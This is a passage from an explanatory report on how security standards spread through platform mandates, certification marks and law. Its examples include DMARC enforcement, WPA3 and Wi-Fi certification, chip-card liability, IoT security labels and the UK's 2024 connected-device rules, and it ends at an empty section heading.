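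Many of the people who measure DMARC also sell something related to it. DMARCguard and Valimail sell DMARC services, and a low enforcement figure helps them find customers. Herr, one of the two editors of RFC 9989, works for Valimail. Berezin works for a direct-marketing firm, which has to comply with the rules. These interests don't make the counts wrong, and anyone can check the counts because DMARC records are public. The interests have more effect on which percentage goes in the headline.

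### Did senders stop at the minimum?

Berezin attributes the low enforcement to Google and Yahoo requiring only that domains have a record, which is all that a very large part of the internet then did. The best evidence for this is the records themselves. The most common one, which 58,064 domains publish word for word, contains only a policy of "none". Another 32,682 domains publish the same text without the final semicolon. Together, these domains make up a fifth of all those with DMARC. Their records give no address for reports, so the owners learn nothing from them and can't use them to prepare for a stricter policy.

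Berezin also points out that the enforcing share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before the scan. This is weaker evidence, because about 4,300 new records with a policy of "none" would have caused the fall even if no existing domain had loosened its policy.

The 2022 study, which predates Google's rules, found that 49.68% of DMARC records had a policy of none, 11.20% had quarantine and 37.14% had reject. Its sample was too different for an exact comparison, but the similar split suggests that many domain owners were already stopping at none. It also suggests that the number of enforcing domains grew along with the number of records.

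The rules probably didn't apply to many of the domain owners in Berezin's scan, since plenty of popular websites don't send 5,000 messages a day to Gmail. These owners may have copied a starter record from a setup guide. Berezin is probably right that the rules led more domains to publish records but did little to change the mix of policies. It is less certain that the rules caused senders to stop at a starter record. A researcher could test this with the archives of the OpenINTEL project, which supplies Berezin's data and goes back to 2016, by counting how many of the domains that first published a record in early 2024 have tightened it since.

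### A mandate that required rejection

The US Department of Homeland Security had already tried a higher minimum. In October 2017 it issued *BOD 18-01*, a binding directive to civilian federal agencies that listed every step at the outset. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, now publishes the directive.

1. Within 30 days, each agency had to submit a plan.
2. Within 90 days, each agency domain needed a DMARC record with at least a policy of none and an address for reports.
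3. Within a year, each domain needed a policy of reject.

Agencies reported their progress every 30 days from the second month, and DHS checked the results with its own scans.

DHS does not appear to have published a final count, but three security companies measured the result during the week of the October 2018 deadline.

| Who counted | Federal domains | Share that complied | What counted as compliance |
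|---|---|---|---|
| Agari | 1,144 | 74% | A reject policy |
| Proofpoint | 1,311 | 60.5% | The directive's DMARC and SPF requirements |
| Valimail | 1,315 | 57% | A strict DMARC policy that met the directive |

The Agari figures come from Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption*, and the others come from Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* and Valimail's *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow*. Agari found 851 domains with a reject policy. If it had used Valimail's longer list and found no more domains with that policy, its figure would have been 65%, so the choice of list could explain more than half of the gap between Agari's and Valimail's figures.

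Even the lowest count is a big improvement on a year earlier, when Agari found a reject policy on fewer than 10% of federal domains. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a comparison of several countries' rules, reports DMARC adoption of over 91% among the regulated agencies within 18 months. That figure appears to include domains with any DMARC record, so it doesn't contradict the lower counts.

The sharpest contrast with the bulk-sender rules is in the share of domains with a DMARC record that enforce it through a policy of quarantine or reject. Agari counted 977 federal domains with a record, of which 866 (89%) enforced it. Among the popular domains in Berezin's scan, the share was 46.9%.

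Part of the federal success was easy to achieve. In mid-2018, according to MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*, 52% of executive-branch domains had a reject policy, but 66% of those sent no email. An agency can set such a domain to reject in minutes, because there is no genuine mail to lose. Only about 18% of all executive-branch domains both sent mail and rejected forgeries. Protecting an unused domain is still worthwhile, since an attacker can forge it as easily as any other. But Google couldn't have forced this part of the change, because a domain that sends no mail has none for Google to block.

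Unlike any platform, DHS could also order an agency to do the work and demand monthly progress reports, and the agencies employed people who could carry out the order. A small company that gets an error message from Gmail may have nobody who understands it. The directive is good evidence that a second step with a set date works on organisations like these agencies, but weaker evidence that it would work on half a million unrelated organisations.

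### Genuine mail that a reject policy blocks

Suppose someone at the bank posts a message to a mailing list. The list's server sends each subscriber a copy from its own envelope address, so SPF passes for the list's domain, which doesn't align with the bank's. The server also adds an unsubscribe link at the bottom, which changes the text, so the bank's DKIM signature no longer matches. The message now fails DMARC just as a forgery would, and if the bank has a reject policy, many subscribers never see it.

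Plain forwarding does less damage. When Bob's old university account forwards a message from the bank to Gmail, the university's server isn't on the bank's SPF list, but the DKIM signature stays valid as long as nobody changes the message. Domains that rely on SPF alone have no signature to fall back on.

Herr and Levine acknowledge that some authorised messages fail DMARC, that this creates "interoperability challenges" which owners should consider before asking for rejection, and that a receiving provider may deliver such mail anyway. Their steps for domain owners begin with publishing records, continue with reading reports and fixing faulty mail, and end with deciding whether to enforce. The standard therefore leaves enforcement optional, and a domain whose staff post to many mailing lists may have good reason to keep its policy at "none".

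That reason doesn't explain every domain with a policy of none. A bank can send statements from a subdomain that nobody uses for discussion and give that subdomain its own reject policy, while staff mail stays at none or quarantine. It also doesn't explain why a domain would publish a record without a report address, since reports don't block mail.

Google exempts forwarded and mailing-list messages from its alignment rule, but it hasn't been clear about the conditions. One version of its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires such messages to carry ARC headers, the forwarding server's signed record of the results of its own checks. Another, otherwise nearly identical version doesn't mention ARC, so someone who runs a mailing list as a hobby has to guess whether the headers are required.

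### The burden on small senders

Small operators that stay under the 5,000-message limit are exempt from some of the rules, but Google requires every sender to set up SPF or DKIM, use TLS, and have matching name and address records for its mail server.

Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for fewer than ten family domains, described the effect in a comment on Berezin's article. Gmail usually marks Kamath's mail as spam, and Hotmail reports that Kamath is on a block list. Kamath has considered moving to quarantine but fears making things worse, and has no time to process the reports that would settle the question. Berezin replied that a free program can read the reports and takes an evening to set up, and that quarantine is safer than it feels. Both may be right, because an evening is easier to spare for a company than for a volunteer who gets nothing visible in return.

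Larger senders get confused as well. In a comment on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, a company complained that Outlook had blocked business-critical messages even though they passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another user suggested that the domains might not align. In a survey by Mailgun, which sells an email-sending service, 36.9% of senders did not know about Google's and Yahoo's rules. Many of them were probably too small for the bulk rules to apply. But Marcel Becker of Yahoo has discouraged senders from relying on a fixed volume threshold, and considers any organisation that regularly sends mass mail a bulk sender.

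Czybik and colleagues emailed 111,951 operators about errors in their SPF records, and two weeks later the operators had fixed 3.3% of the faulty entries. The final figure was probably higher, since the replies were positive and several operators promised repairs. Still, notifying operators seems to achieve much less than rejecting their mail.

### The power of two receivers

Google Workspace receives mail for 21.8% of popular domains and Microsoft 365 for 16.8%, a combined 38.6%. Proofpoint, the next named provider, has 1.9%. In a comment on Berezin's article, Jukka Ruohonen recalled that Google and Microsoft's combined share was about a quarter in 2019.

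These percentages count domains whose owners pay Google or Microsoft to handle their mail. Google's bulk-sender rules cover only personal Gmail accounts, not Workspace, and Microsoft's cover its free consumer services. The pressure on senders therefore comes from consumer accounts, which the percentages don't measure. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen. The 38.6% shows how much further the rules could reach if both companies extended them to business customers.

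There is a good case for using this power. In the threshold model, the rules raised s, the benefit of adopting alone, because a company that set up authentication could reach its Gmail customers whatever other companies did. No standards body could have offered that benefit. Google also moved faster than the IETF, giving senders four months' notice, whereas the IETF took eleven years to move DMARC onto the standards track.

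The objection is that nobody outside these companies has a formal say. Google writes the rules on a help page, judges who has broken them, and gives no help with delivery problems to senders that don't comply. A sender that disagrees can't take its mail elsewhere, because the recipients have chosen Gmail. Google and Microsoft also sell email hosting, so they gain when running an independent mail server becomes harder. The share of popular domains that run their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in 2026. The decline was visible years before the rules took effect in 2024, so they can't be its main cause, but they give the remaining independent operators another reason to stop running their own servers.

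In the email case, all three companies required the same publicly documented protocols, which limited the damage because a sender could do the work once and satisfy them all. If each had required its own identity scheme, small senders would have had to implement three, and switching providers would have become harder for everyone. Drafters who expect platforms to enforce a standard can encourage shared requirements by defining the levels themselves. A platform can then require level 2 from a certain date, and outsiders can see what that means and argue about whether it is reasonable.

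### Setting the minimum and raising it

A platform's first minimum has to be low enough for most senders to meet, or the platform will block mail that its users want. But it should also help senders prepare for the next step. Google's minimum didn't do this, because it accepted DMARC records with no report address. The federal directive required a report address from the start, so each agency could find its faulty systems before the reject deadline.

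The platform needs to set a date for the second step when it announces the first. Google writes that it will probably require alignment with both SPF and DKIM eventually, which gives senders no reason to budget for the work this year. A timetable for bulk email could look like this, though a platform would adjust the intervals to its own data.

| Month | Minimum for bulk senders | Treatment of mail that falls short |
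|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, but the platform publishes the whole timetable and a free checking tool | Delivered as before, with the failure visible in the tool |
| 6 | Aligned mail, and a DMARC record with a working report address | Temporary errors on 1% of it, then on a growing share |
| 18 | A policy of quarantine | Temporary errors, then refusal |
| 30 | A policy of reject for domains that send only automated mail | Refusal |

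The last two steps need an exemption, with a threshold the platform can measure, for domains with a lot of mailing-list traffic. For example, it could cover any domain that sends more than 1% of its wanted mail through lists or forwarding servers. The sender shouldn't have to prove this, because the platform already has the data.

When a platform rejects an email, it should tell the sender which check failed and for which domain, as Google largely does with its error codes. Senders should also be able to reach a person when their mail passes the checks and still bounces. Google offers that help only to senders who meet all its requirements, including one-click unsubscribe, so a company with a missing unsubscribe link can't get help with an unrelated fault.

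Google's rule permanently treats a charity as a bulk sender if it sends 5,000 appeals on one day in December. A limit based on the past year's mail would cover the same large companies and let the charity return to the simpler rules.

Before each step, the platform should publish the share of wanted mail that would fail at the next level. If the share is 0.2%, the platform can go ahead while contacting the senders responsible. If it is 5%, the platform should postpone the step, set a new date, and report which kinds of sender are failing. When many senders have the same fault, it often lies in a single mail service they all use.

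## Testing and certifying products

A certification scheme acts before a product is in use, whereas a platform such as Gmail can refuse traffic only afterwards. The scheme's owner licenses a mark to products that pass a set of tests. The owner can make a feature compulsory for those products by adding it to the tests, even if the underlying standard leaves it optional. The effect depends on whether buyers look for the mark and whether anyone uses the feature after the sale.

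### How a product earns the Wi-Fi mark

The IEEE, an engineering body, writes 802.11, the technical standard for Wi-Fi. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, owns the "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" mark and chooses the set of 802.11 features, called a profile, that a product must support to carry the mark. According to EdTech Magazine's *Look for Wi-Fi Alliance Certification to Ensure Upgraded Security* (2023), the version of 802.11 behind Wi-Fi 6 does not entirely require WPA3, the current generation of Wi-Fi security, but the Alliance does.

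The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020) sets out the procedure, which is open only to companies that pay a membership fee.

1. The maker applies to the Alliance and receives an identification number.
2. The maker chooses an authorised test laboratory, agrees a price with it and sends two samples.
3. The laboratory runs the Alliance's tests. The maker can't change the product during testing, but after a failure it can modify the product and try again as often as it likes.
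4. Alliance staff review the results and grant the certificate. The maker can then put the mark on the product and its packaging.

The certificate lasts for the life of the equipment. A maker that materially changes the hardware or software must have the product retested, but the Alliance relies on the maker to report the change. According to RCR Wireless, makers can test certain modified products on their own premises, and products with identical Wi-Fi designs, such as several television models with the same Wi-Fi module, need no new tests.

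A maker can sell a router without the Wi-Fi Alliance's mark, but it may lose some customers. In eWeek's *Wi-Fi Alliance to Promote WLAN Security*, John Greiner, the chief technology officer of a New York legal charity, said the mark helped him screen out products more quickly. The Alliance can make a feature compulsory only because enough buyers use the mark this way.

### From WPA2 to WPA3

On a WPA2 network with a shared password, an attacker can record a device logging in and then test guesses at the password on another computer, as fast as that computer allows. WPA3 replaces this login with one that forces the attacker to contact the network for every guess.

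The Wi-Fi Alliance has introduced each generation of security as a voluntary certification and later made it mandatory. The dates below come from a release on Presseportal, the Alliance's *WPA2 Security Now Mandatory for Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Products* (2006), Vanhoef's *WPA3 missed opportunity* (2018) and Orr and Derham's *Wi-Fi Security Roadmap and WPA3 Updates* (2020).

| Generation | First certifications | Compulsory for new certified products | Interval |
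|---|---|---|---|
| WPA | April 2003 | September 2003 | 5 months |
| WPA2 | September 2004 | March 2006 | 18 months |
| WPA3 | June 2018 | July 2020 | 2 years |

Makers were able to build the feature while it was voluntary. Nearly 600 products had WPA2 certification by the time it became compulsory, and the test laboratory DEKRA counted more than 2,000 with WPA3 shortly before the 2020 deadline. But DEKRA's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED WPA3 Will Be Mandatory from July, 2020* told clients that products with an existing certificate did not need a new one, so a router certified without WPA3 in 2019 could stay on sale with the certification mark.

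The requirements of WPA3 have also changed. When it launched, Vanhoef, a security researcher, complained that only one of the four features the Wi-Fi Alliance had announced was compulsory. In 2019 researchers found that the time a device took to process a password during the new login could reveal information about the password. The Alliance replied in *Does WPA3 remain secure?* that software updates would fix this and that certification now included extra tests. A 2020 revision then required a better way of processing the password. As Vanhoef (2023) pointed out, the Alliance still called the revised version WPA3, so a buyer can't easily tell which version a device has.

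### Protected management frames

Wi-Fi devices use short messages called management frames to join and leave a network. Without protection, anyone nearby can forge a message that disconnects a device. The Wi-Fi Alliance explains that an attacker can use this to keep a device offline, or to force a new login and record it for guessing the password. Protected management frames (PMF) let the device detect and ignore the forgery.

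According to a notice reposted on the forum emc.wiki, the first broad requirement for Protected Management Frames (PMF) came in July 2014, when products that used 802.11ac, then a new version of Wi-Fi, had to support PMF to be certified. Since July 2020, every newly certified device has had to support it. A network's owner can still set PMF to "disable", "capable" or "mandatory". With "capable", devices that support PMF use it and others connect without it.

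WPA3 connections always use PMF, but a router in transition mode also accepts WPA2 devices, which may connect without it. Jisc's *WPA3, Wi-Fi 6E and eduroam* tells British universities that they are not allowed to require PMF in the 2.4 and 5 GHz bands on eduroam, the Wi-Fi service that universities share, because visitors with older devices couldn't connect.

### The default, and the rule for a new band

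The Wi-Fi Alliance's *WPA3 Specification* (2024) requires products to support WPA3 and also sets a default for its use. A router that accepts WPA2 passwords must also offer WPA3 unless an administrator explicitly chooses WPA2 only. A new phone will therefore normally use WPA3 on a router whose settings haven't been changed. But the two modes share one password, so an attacker can still record a WPA2 login and use it to guess the password.

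The specification lets a router end transition mode by telling devices to stop using WPA2 on that network. Devices remember the instruction, much as browsers remember HSTS. Routers are not allowed to send it by default, because a device that obeyed it could no longer connect to an older access point on the same network. The owner therefore has to know that the setting exists and that every access point supports WPA3.

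In the 6 GHz band, which regulators opened to Wi-Fi only in 2020, the Alliance could be much stricter.

| | 2.4 and 5 GHz | 6 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting WPA2 passwords | Allowed | Forbidden |
| PMF | Optional for WPA2 devices | Always required |
| Open networks without encryption | Allowed | Forbidden |

No existing device used the 6 GHz band, so the rule requiring devices to use the protection there disconnected nobody. Drafters will rarely have such an easy opportunity to make a protection mandatory to use, and it lasts only until products without the protection go on sale. The rule does not cover the older bands, which most 6 GHz routers also use.

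### What deployed networks use

WPA3 is rare in surveys of working networks. *Why is WPA3 adoption so slow* (2026), a blog post by a wireless engineer, reports figures from the equipment maker HPE–Juniper. For *In Numeris Veritas* (2025), Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues searched a crowdsourced database for networks at factories, power stations and similar sites. Kaspersky's *Wardriving assessment across Mexico* and Astillo, Sengupta and Vanhoef's *Open Challenges for Secure and Scalable Wi-Fi Connectivity in Rural Areas* (2026) cover networks that researchers recorded while driving.

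| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Why is WPA3 adoption so slow* | Logins on one vendor's equipment | About 10% used WPA3 |
| Kampourakis and colleagues | 1,087 industrial networks | 1.9% used WPA3 and 73.9% WPA2 |
| Kaspersky | 84,588 signals in three Mexican cities | 78–81% used WPA2, depending on the city |
| Astillo and colleagues | 2,620 networks in the Philippines | 19.6% still accepted TKIP, the encryption from 2003's WPA |
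| Astillo and colleagues | 6,464 networks in India | 13.2% still accepted TKIP |

None of these surveys shows how many of the routers could have run WPA3. Old equipment explains part of the result, and the industrial sample includes networks that nobody had checked since 2020. Age is less likely to explain a gap in the vendor's figures. Only 1% of the WPA3 logins used the Personal version, which is for networks with a shared password, while 99% used the Enterprise version. WPA3-Enterprise differs from its WPA2 equivalent mainly in requiring PMF, so it causes fewer problems for older devices.

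Home internet providers have a practical reason to avoid WPA3-Personal. Some older devices fail to connect when a router offers both WPA2 and WPA3, known as transition mode, although under the standard they should ignore options they don't recognise. A provider that turned on transition mode would get support calls from customers whose printers had stopped working. In 2024 the Wi-Fi Alliance added a compatibility mode, which announces WPA3 in a separate field that older devices ignore. But most existing WPA3 devices don't read that field either, so they fall back to WPA2 even though the router supports WPA3.

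CableLabs' *Wi-Fi 7 and WPA3 Security Compatibility* (2026) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which router makers and device makers each wait for the other to support the new field. Wi-Fi 7 adds some pressure because a device can't use its new features over a WPA2 connection, but the device can still drop back to Wi-Fi 6 and use WPA2. Wi-Fi 7 is also still uncommon, with 7.2% adoption in the United States in early 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

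Certification can spread weaknesses as well as protections. In 2006 the Wi-Fi Alliance introduced Wi-Fi Protected Setup, which lets people connect a device with a short PIN. Researchers showed in 2011 that an attacker could guess the PIN. Kaspersky found that about half of the WPA2 and WPA3 networks it examined in Mexico still offered this method.

### Payment cards and the cost of fraud

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks have more power over shops than the Wi-Fi Alliance has over router makers, because a shop can't take cards without a contract. Each network sets rules for banks, and a shop's bank passes them on to the shop.

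Until October 2015, if a criminal copied the magnetic stripe of an American card and used the copy in a shop, the bank that had issued the card usually bore the loss. The card networks then shifted the loss to whichever side had not adopted chips, which are much harder to copy. No rule required shops to replace their terminals, but a shop that could read only the stripe generally paid for the fraud if the bank had issued a chip card.

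Visa counted about 392,000 American shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015, and 3.7 million in 2019, or roughly 80% of the total. It also reported that counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015.

A shop's incentive to buy a terminal depended on how much fraud it faced. If a terminal costs $500, an electronics shop that loses $2,000 a year to counterfeit cards recovers the cost in three months, but a café that loses $50 a year needs ten years. Petrol stations needed a terminal at every pump, and Visa and Mastercard postponed the stations' deadline from October 2017 to April 2021.

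Chips also don't prevent fraud in purchases where the shop never handles the card. Britain made a similar change in 2005. APACS, the trade body for British card payments, reported that fraud losses on purchases made online, by phone or by post rose from £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so criminals switching away from counterfeit cards can explain only part of the rise.

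The networks used the same contracts to impose general security rules. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), first published in 2004, applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. For example, a shop may not keep a card's security code after a payment has gone through, and must encrypt card numbers sent over public networks. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, usually by an outside assessor, while most small ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Merchants that break the rules risk fines and, ultimately, losing the ability to take cards.

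A company that passes an assessment may not stay compliant. Verizon, which sells these assessments, checked organisations between their formal reviews and found that 27.9% met every requirement in 2019, down from 55.4% in 2016. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, two months before attackers began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it. A Visa executive had argued in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of the breach, but even if that is true, customers learn about the lapse only after the theft.

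### Labels for consumer devices

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020 for products such as cameras and smart locks. The label has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as no shared default passwords and a way to install updates | Maker's declaration |
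| 2 | Secure development, such as analysing likely attacks during design | Maker's declaration and supporting evidence |
| 3 | Analysis of the product's software for known weaknesses | Approved laboratory |
| 4 | Attempts to break into the product | Approved laboratory |

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had given its cybersecurity label to more than 200 products by October 2022. Some of these labels were mandatory, because Singapore has required at least Level 1 for home routers since April 2021. Finland and Germany agreed to recognise the labels, which lets a maker use one assessment in several markets.

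Labels with several levels let a small company start cheaply and give a careful company something to advertise. But a shopper who sees two stars out of four may not realise that no laboratory has tested the product. The label could prevent this misunderstanding by stating "maker's own declaration" beside the level.

In March 2024, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for a single voluntary mark, the Cyber Trust Mark, which combines a shield logo with a code that shoppers can scan for details such as how long the maker will provide updates. The White House launched the programme in January 2025. Later that year, the commission began investigating UL Solutions, the testing company it had chosen as lead administrator, over its links to China. UL Solutions withdrew in December 2025, before any product had carried the mark.

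An executive order of June 2025 kept a plan to require the programme's mark on consumer devices sold to the federal government from 4 January 2027. This requirement would give makers a strong reason to apply, but they also need an administrator to apply to and laboratories ready to test their products.

### Do labels change what people buy?

In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice and willingness to pay*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) asked 3,000 people in the UK to choose between imaginary devices that differed in price, functions and label. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the label designs, they were willing to pay as much for security as for better functions.

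People choosing an imaginary device spend no money, though, and may act differently in a shop. For *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior*, Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues (2019) interviewed 24 people who had bought connected devices. When asked to rank what mattered in a purchase, these buyers put privacy and security among the top factors after features and price, but most had not considered either before buying the device they owned.

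*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) compared what people said they would pay for goods in general with what they actually paid. Across 28 studies, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payments was 1.35. At that ratio, a shopper who says they would pay £13.50 extra for a secure camera would really pay £10. Some of the studies found a much larger gap.

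An experiment with real money was more encouraging for labels. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2023) gave 180 participants a financial incentive to state the most they would really pay. Participants still paid significantly more for devices with better practices. They placed the highest value on cloud storage that didn't identify them and the lowest on multi-factor login, mainly because it was inconvenient. A label may therefore do little to make buyers want a protection they find annoying, such as an agent's repeated requests for approval.

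Participants in the experiment were also paying attention when they saw the label. None of these studies measured sales in an ordinary shop, where a label competes with brands, reviews and discounts. A scheme can rely more safely on professional buyers, because they can require the mark in a contract and reject products that lack it.

### When the least trustworthy apply first

Websites in the early 2000s could display a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a company that reviewed their policies for a fee. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, using a security company's tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software. It found that 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of those without it.

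Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from the seal because visitors had reason to doubt them, while well-known honest companies could manage without it. If the certifier's checks are too weak to reject bad applicants, they end up overrepresented among sites with the seal, even though the seal hasn't made them worse. Economists call this adverse selection.

Suppose 250 of 10,000 websites are dishonest. A tenth of the honest sites apply for a seal, and a fifth of the dishonest ones do.

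| Dishonest applicants the certifier rejects | Dishonest share with the seal | Dishonest share without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% (50 of 1,025) | 2.2% (200 of 8,975) |
| Half | 2.5% (25 of 1,000) | 2.5% (225 of 9,000) |
| 90% | 0.5% (5 of 980) | 2.7% (245 of 9,020) |

In this example the seal is misleading if the certifier catches fewer than half of the dishonest applicants, and it helps only if the certifier catches more than half. Edelman found that sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was more selective, were slightly more trustworthy than average. Compulsory certification removes the problem of who applies, but it doesn't improve a weak test.

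### What to settle before issuing a mark

The drafter of an agent standard should begin with requirements that two laboratories would test in the same way. They could test "The server shall provide appropriate authentication" differently. A better version is "With its settings unchanged after installation, the server shall refuse every tool call that lacks valid credentials, and shall record the refusal." Under this wording, laboratories also test the product as customers receive it, which matters because buyers could learn little from a product's WPA3 support about the mode their network would use. For the same reason, a pass in MCP's official conformance tests should not be enough to earn the certification mark.

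Laboratories have a reason to be lenient if applicants choose and pay them. The scheme's owner can assign laboratories instead, or have a second laboratory repeat a random tenth of the tests that products passed and suspend any laboratory whose results often differ from the repeat results. Self-declaration is acceptable for low-risk products if the mark shows that the product was self-declared and the maker must supply evidence on request.

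The certificate also needs an expiry date. Wi-Fi certificates last for the product's lifetime, which suits hardware that rarely changes better than agent software that may change every week. A workable rule for agents would require automated tests on every release and an outside assessment each year, and would put the year of the requirements in the name of the mark. Buyers could then tell whether a product met the 2027 rules or the 2029 rules, whereas the name WPA3 doesn't show which year's requirements a product met. Somebody has to enforce the expiry date. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged the privacy certifier TRUSTe with skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised, and the company settled.

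After products go on sale, the owner should buy some anonymously and test them, because a maker can prepare the samples it sends to a laboratory. The sample needn't be large. If 20 of 200 certified products have stopped complying, testing 20 at random gives nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one. A fee on each certificate can pay for the testing, so the budget grows with the number of products. For an online agent service, testers can open an ordinary customer account and send requests that the service should refuse.

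The rules for withdrawing the mark should state who decides, how long the maker has to fix a fault and how it can appeal. The maker might have seven days to fix a fault that exposes customers to immediate harm, and ninety to supply a missing document. The mark's owner also needs a public register that customers' software can check automatically and that still lists withdrawn and expired products. The Wi-Fi Alliance lets members keep a certified product off its public list and removes products that their makers declare obsolete, so someone with an old router may be unable to look it up. Before handing over a task, an agent could check such a register and refuse to deal with a service that had lost its mark.

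## Writing standards into law, from connected devices to telephone calls

A company that doesn't want a certification mark can usually sell its product without one. A law can forbid the sale, but lawmakers generally adopt only parts of a standard, and its wording affects which parts they can use.

### Mirai and the voluntary code

In late 2016 a program called Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by trying a list of about 60 factory-set usernames and passwords. Its operators could then order all the devices to flood a target with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, traced its growth to a peak of 600,000 infections. They concluded that even beginners' techniques could take over enough cheap devices to threaten some of the best-defended targets. In October 2016, an attack on Dyn, which ran domain name servers,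 made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people.

An infected camera kept working, so its owner rarely noticed and its maker lost no sales. As in Varian's example of antivirus software, the people who could have prevented the attacks did not suffer from them.

Two years later the UK Government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) set out thirteen guidelines for makers of these devices, known as the Internet of Things (IoT). The blog post *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services* conceded that the code contained nothing groundbreaking, but argued that every product should have to meet at least this minimum. But the code was voluntary. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) said of a similar Australian draft that such a code "does not mandate anything, it merely recommends".

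ETSI developed the British code into a European standard, EN 303 645, which it published in June 2020. The standard has 33 mandatory provisions, marked "shall", and 35 recommendations, marked "should". Some mandatory provisions are conditional, such as the rule on generating factory passwords, which applies only to devices that come with them. Makers must record a justification for each recommendation they don't follow, whereas RFC 2119 has no such requirement for departing from a SHOULD. The standard bound only makers who chose to use it.

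### What the UK made binding

The UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* let ministers set security requirements by regulation. They did so in the UK Government's *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), which took effect on 29 April 2024. The table compares these regulations with the code's guidelines, as listed in SAFECode's *UK Releases Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*.

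| Guideline in the 2018 code | Legal duty since April 2024 |
|---|---|
| No default passwords | Each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user, and not easy to guess |
| Have a vulnerability disclosure policy | Publish a contact for reporting security faults, and say when the reporter will get an acknowledgement and updates |
| Keep software updated | Publish the minimum period for which the product will get security updates |
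| Store credentials securely, communicate securely, protect personal data, check input data, and six others | None |

A maker can satisfy all three duties by following four of the 68 numbered provisions in EN 303 645. A current Japanese or Singaporean security label also satisfies the duties.

The choice of these three goes back to the code. Its official Chinese edition, *消费类物联网设备安全行为准则*, issued by DCMS, the British ministry then responsible for digital policy, gives the first three guidelines priority because they would bring the largest security benefit in the short term. They are also easy to check. An official can find a maker's reporting contact and update period on its website, and can buy two cameras to see whether they share a password. Checking whether a device "minimises exposed attack surfaces" takes an expert, and experts might disagree.

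The law left out much of what the guidelines recommended. The third guideline was that makers should keep software updated, but the law only requires them to publish how long they will do so. It sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by promising one month of updates, though it can't shorten the period after publishing it. The law also bans shared and guessable passwords but doesn't expressly require a device to have a password.

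The regulations also exempt several kinds of product, including desktop computers, medical devices and charge points for electric vehicles. Other rules already apply to some of these.

### Did device makers change?

The best before-and-after evidence concerns the second duty. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports the security company Copper Horse's eighth yearly survey of popular device makers around the world. The survey checks whether each maker gives security researchers a public way to report a fault.

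| Year | Makers with a disclosure policy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The jump in 2024 coincides with the UK law, but the trend around that point is hard to interpret because a large expansion of the sample caused the fall in 2023. The share rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022, and only slightly faster, by 4.9 points, in the first full year after the law.

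The researchers also count makers whose policies give some information on timing. This measure fits the law more closely, because the UK regulations require that information and a voluntary policy could easily omit it. The share of makers providing it more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to about 21%, and reached 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies cite the UK law by name. The law probably led some makers to write policies and others to add timings, although the survey can't show how many would have done so anyway.

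To compare shops in different countries, Panesar and colleagues looked up the makers of the most popular connected products at several retailers in each region.

| Region | Makers with a policy, 2024 | Makers with a policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK (six retailers) | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Europe (five retailers) | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| United States (three retailers) | 45.3% | 77.8% |

Britain has the highest share of makers with a policy, and every sampled maker at Currys, John Lewis and Argos had one. But the biggest rise was in the United States, which had no equivalent duty for consumer devices. Global brands may have written one policy for the UK and applied it everywhere. Some of the American rise also comes from a change in sampling, because the researchers limited the sample to 15 makers per shop in 2025, and Walmart's sample had included 29 the year before.

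The results are worse for makers that few shoppers have heard of. Of the 68 makers that joined the survey in 2025, only 16 had a policy. By contrast, 44 of 48 companies selling connected devices to businesses had one. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* found that 28% of 75 makers of popular consumer devices had no easy-to-find way to report a fault. That result is much better than the Copper Horse figure, probably because the Consumer Reports study covered a smaller group of well-known makers.

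### The enforcement record

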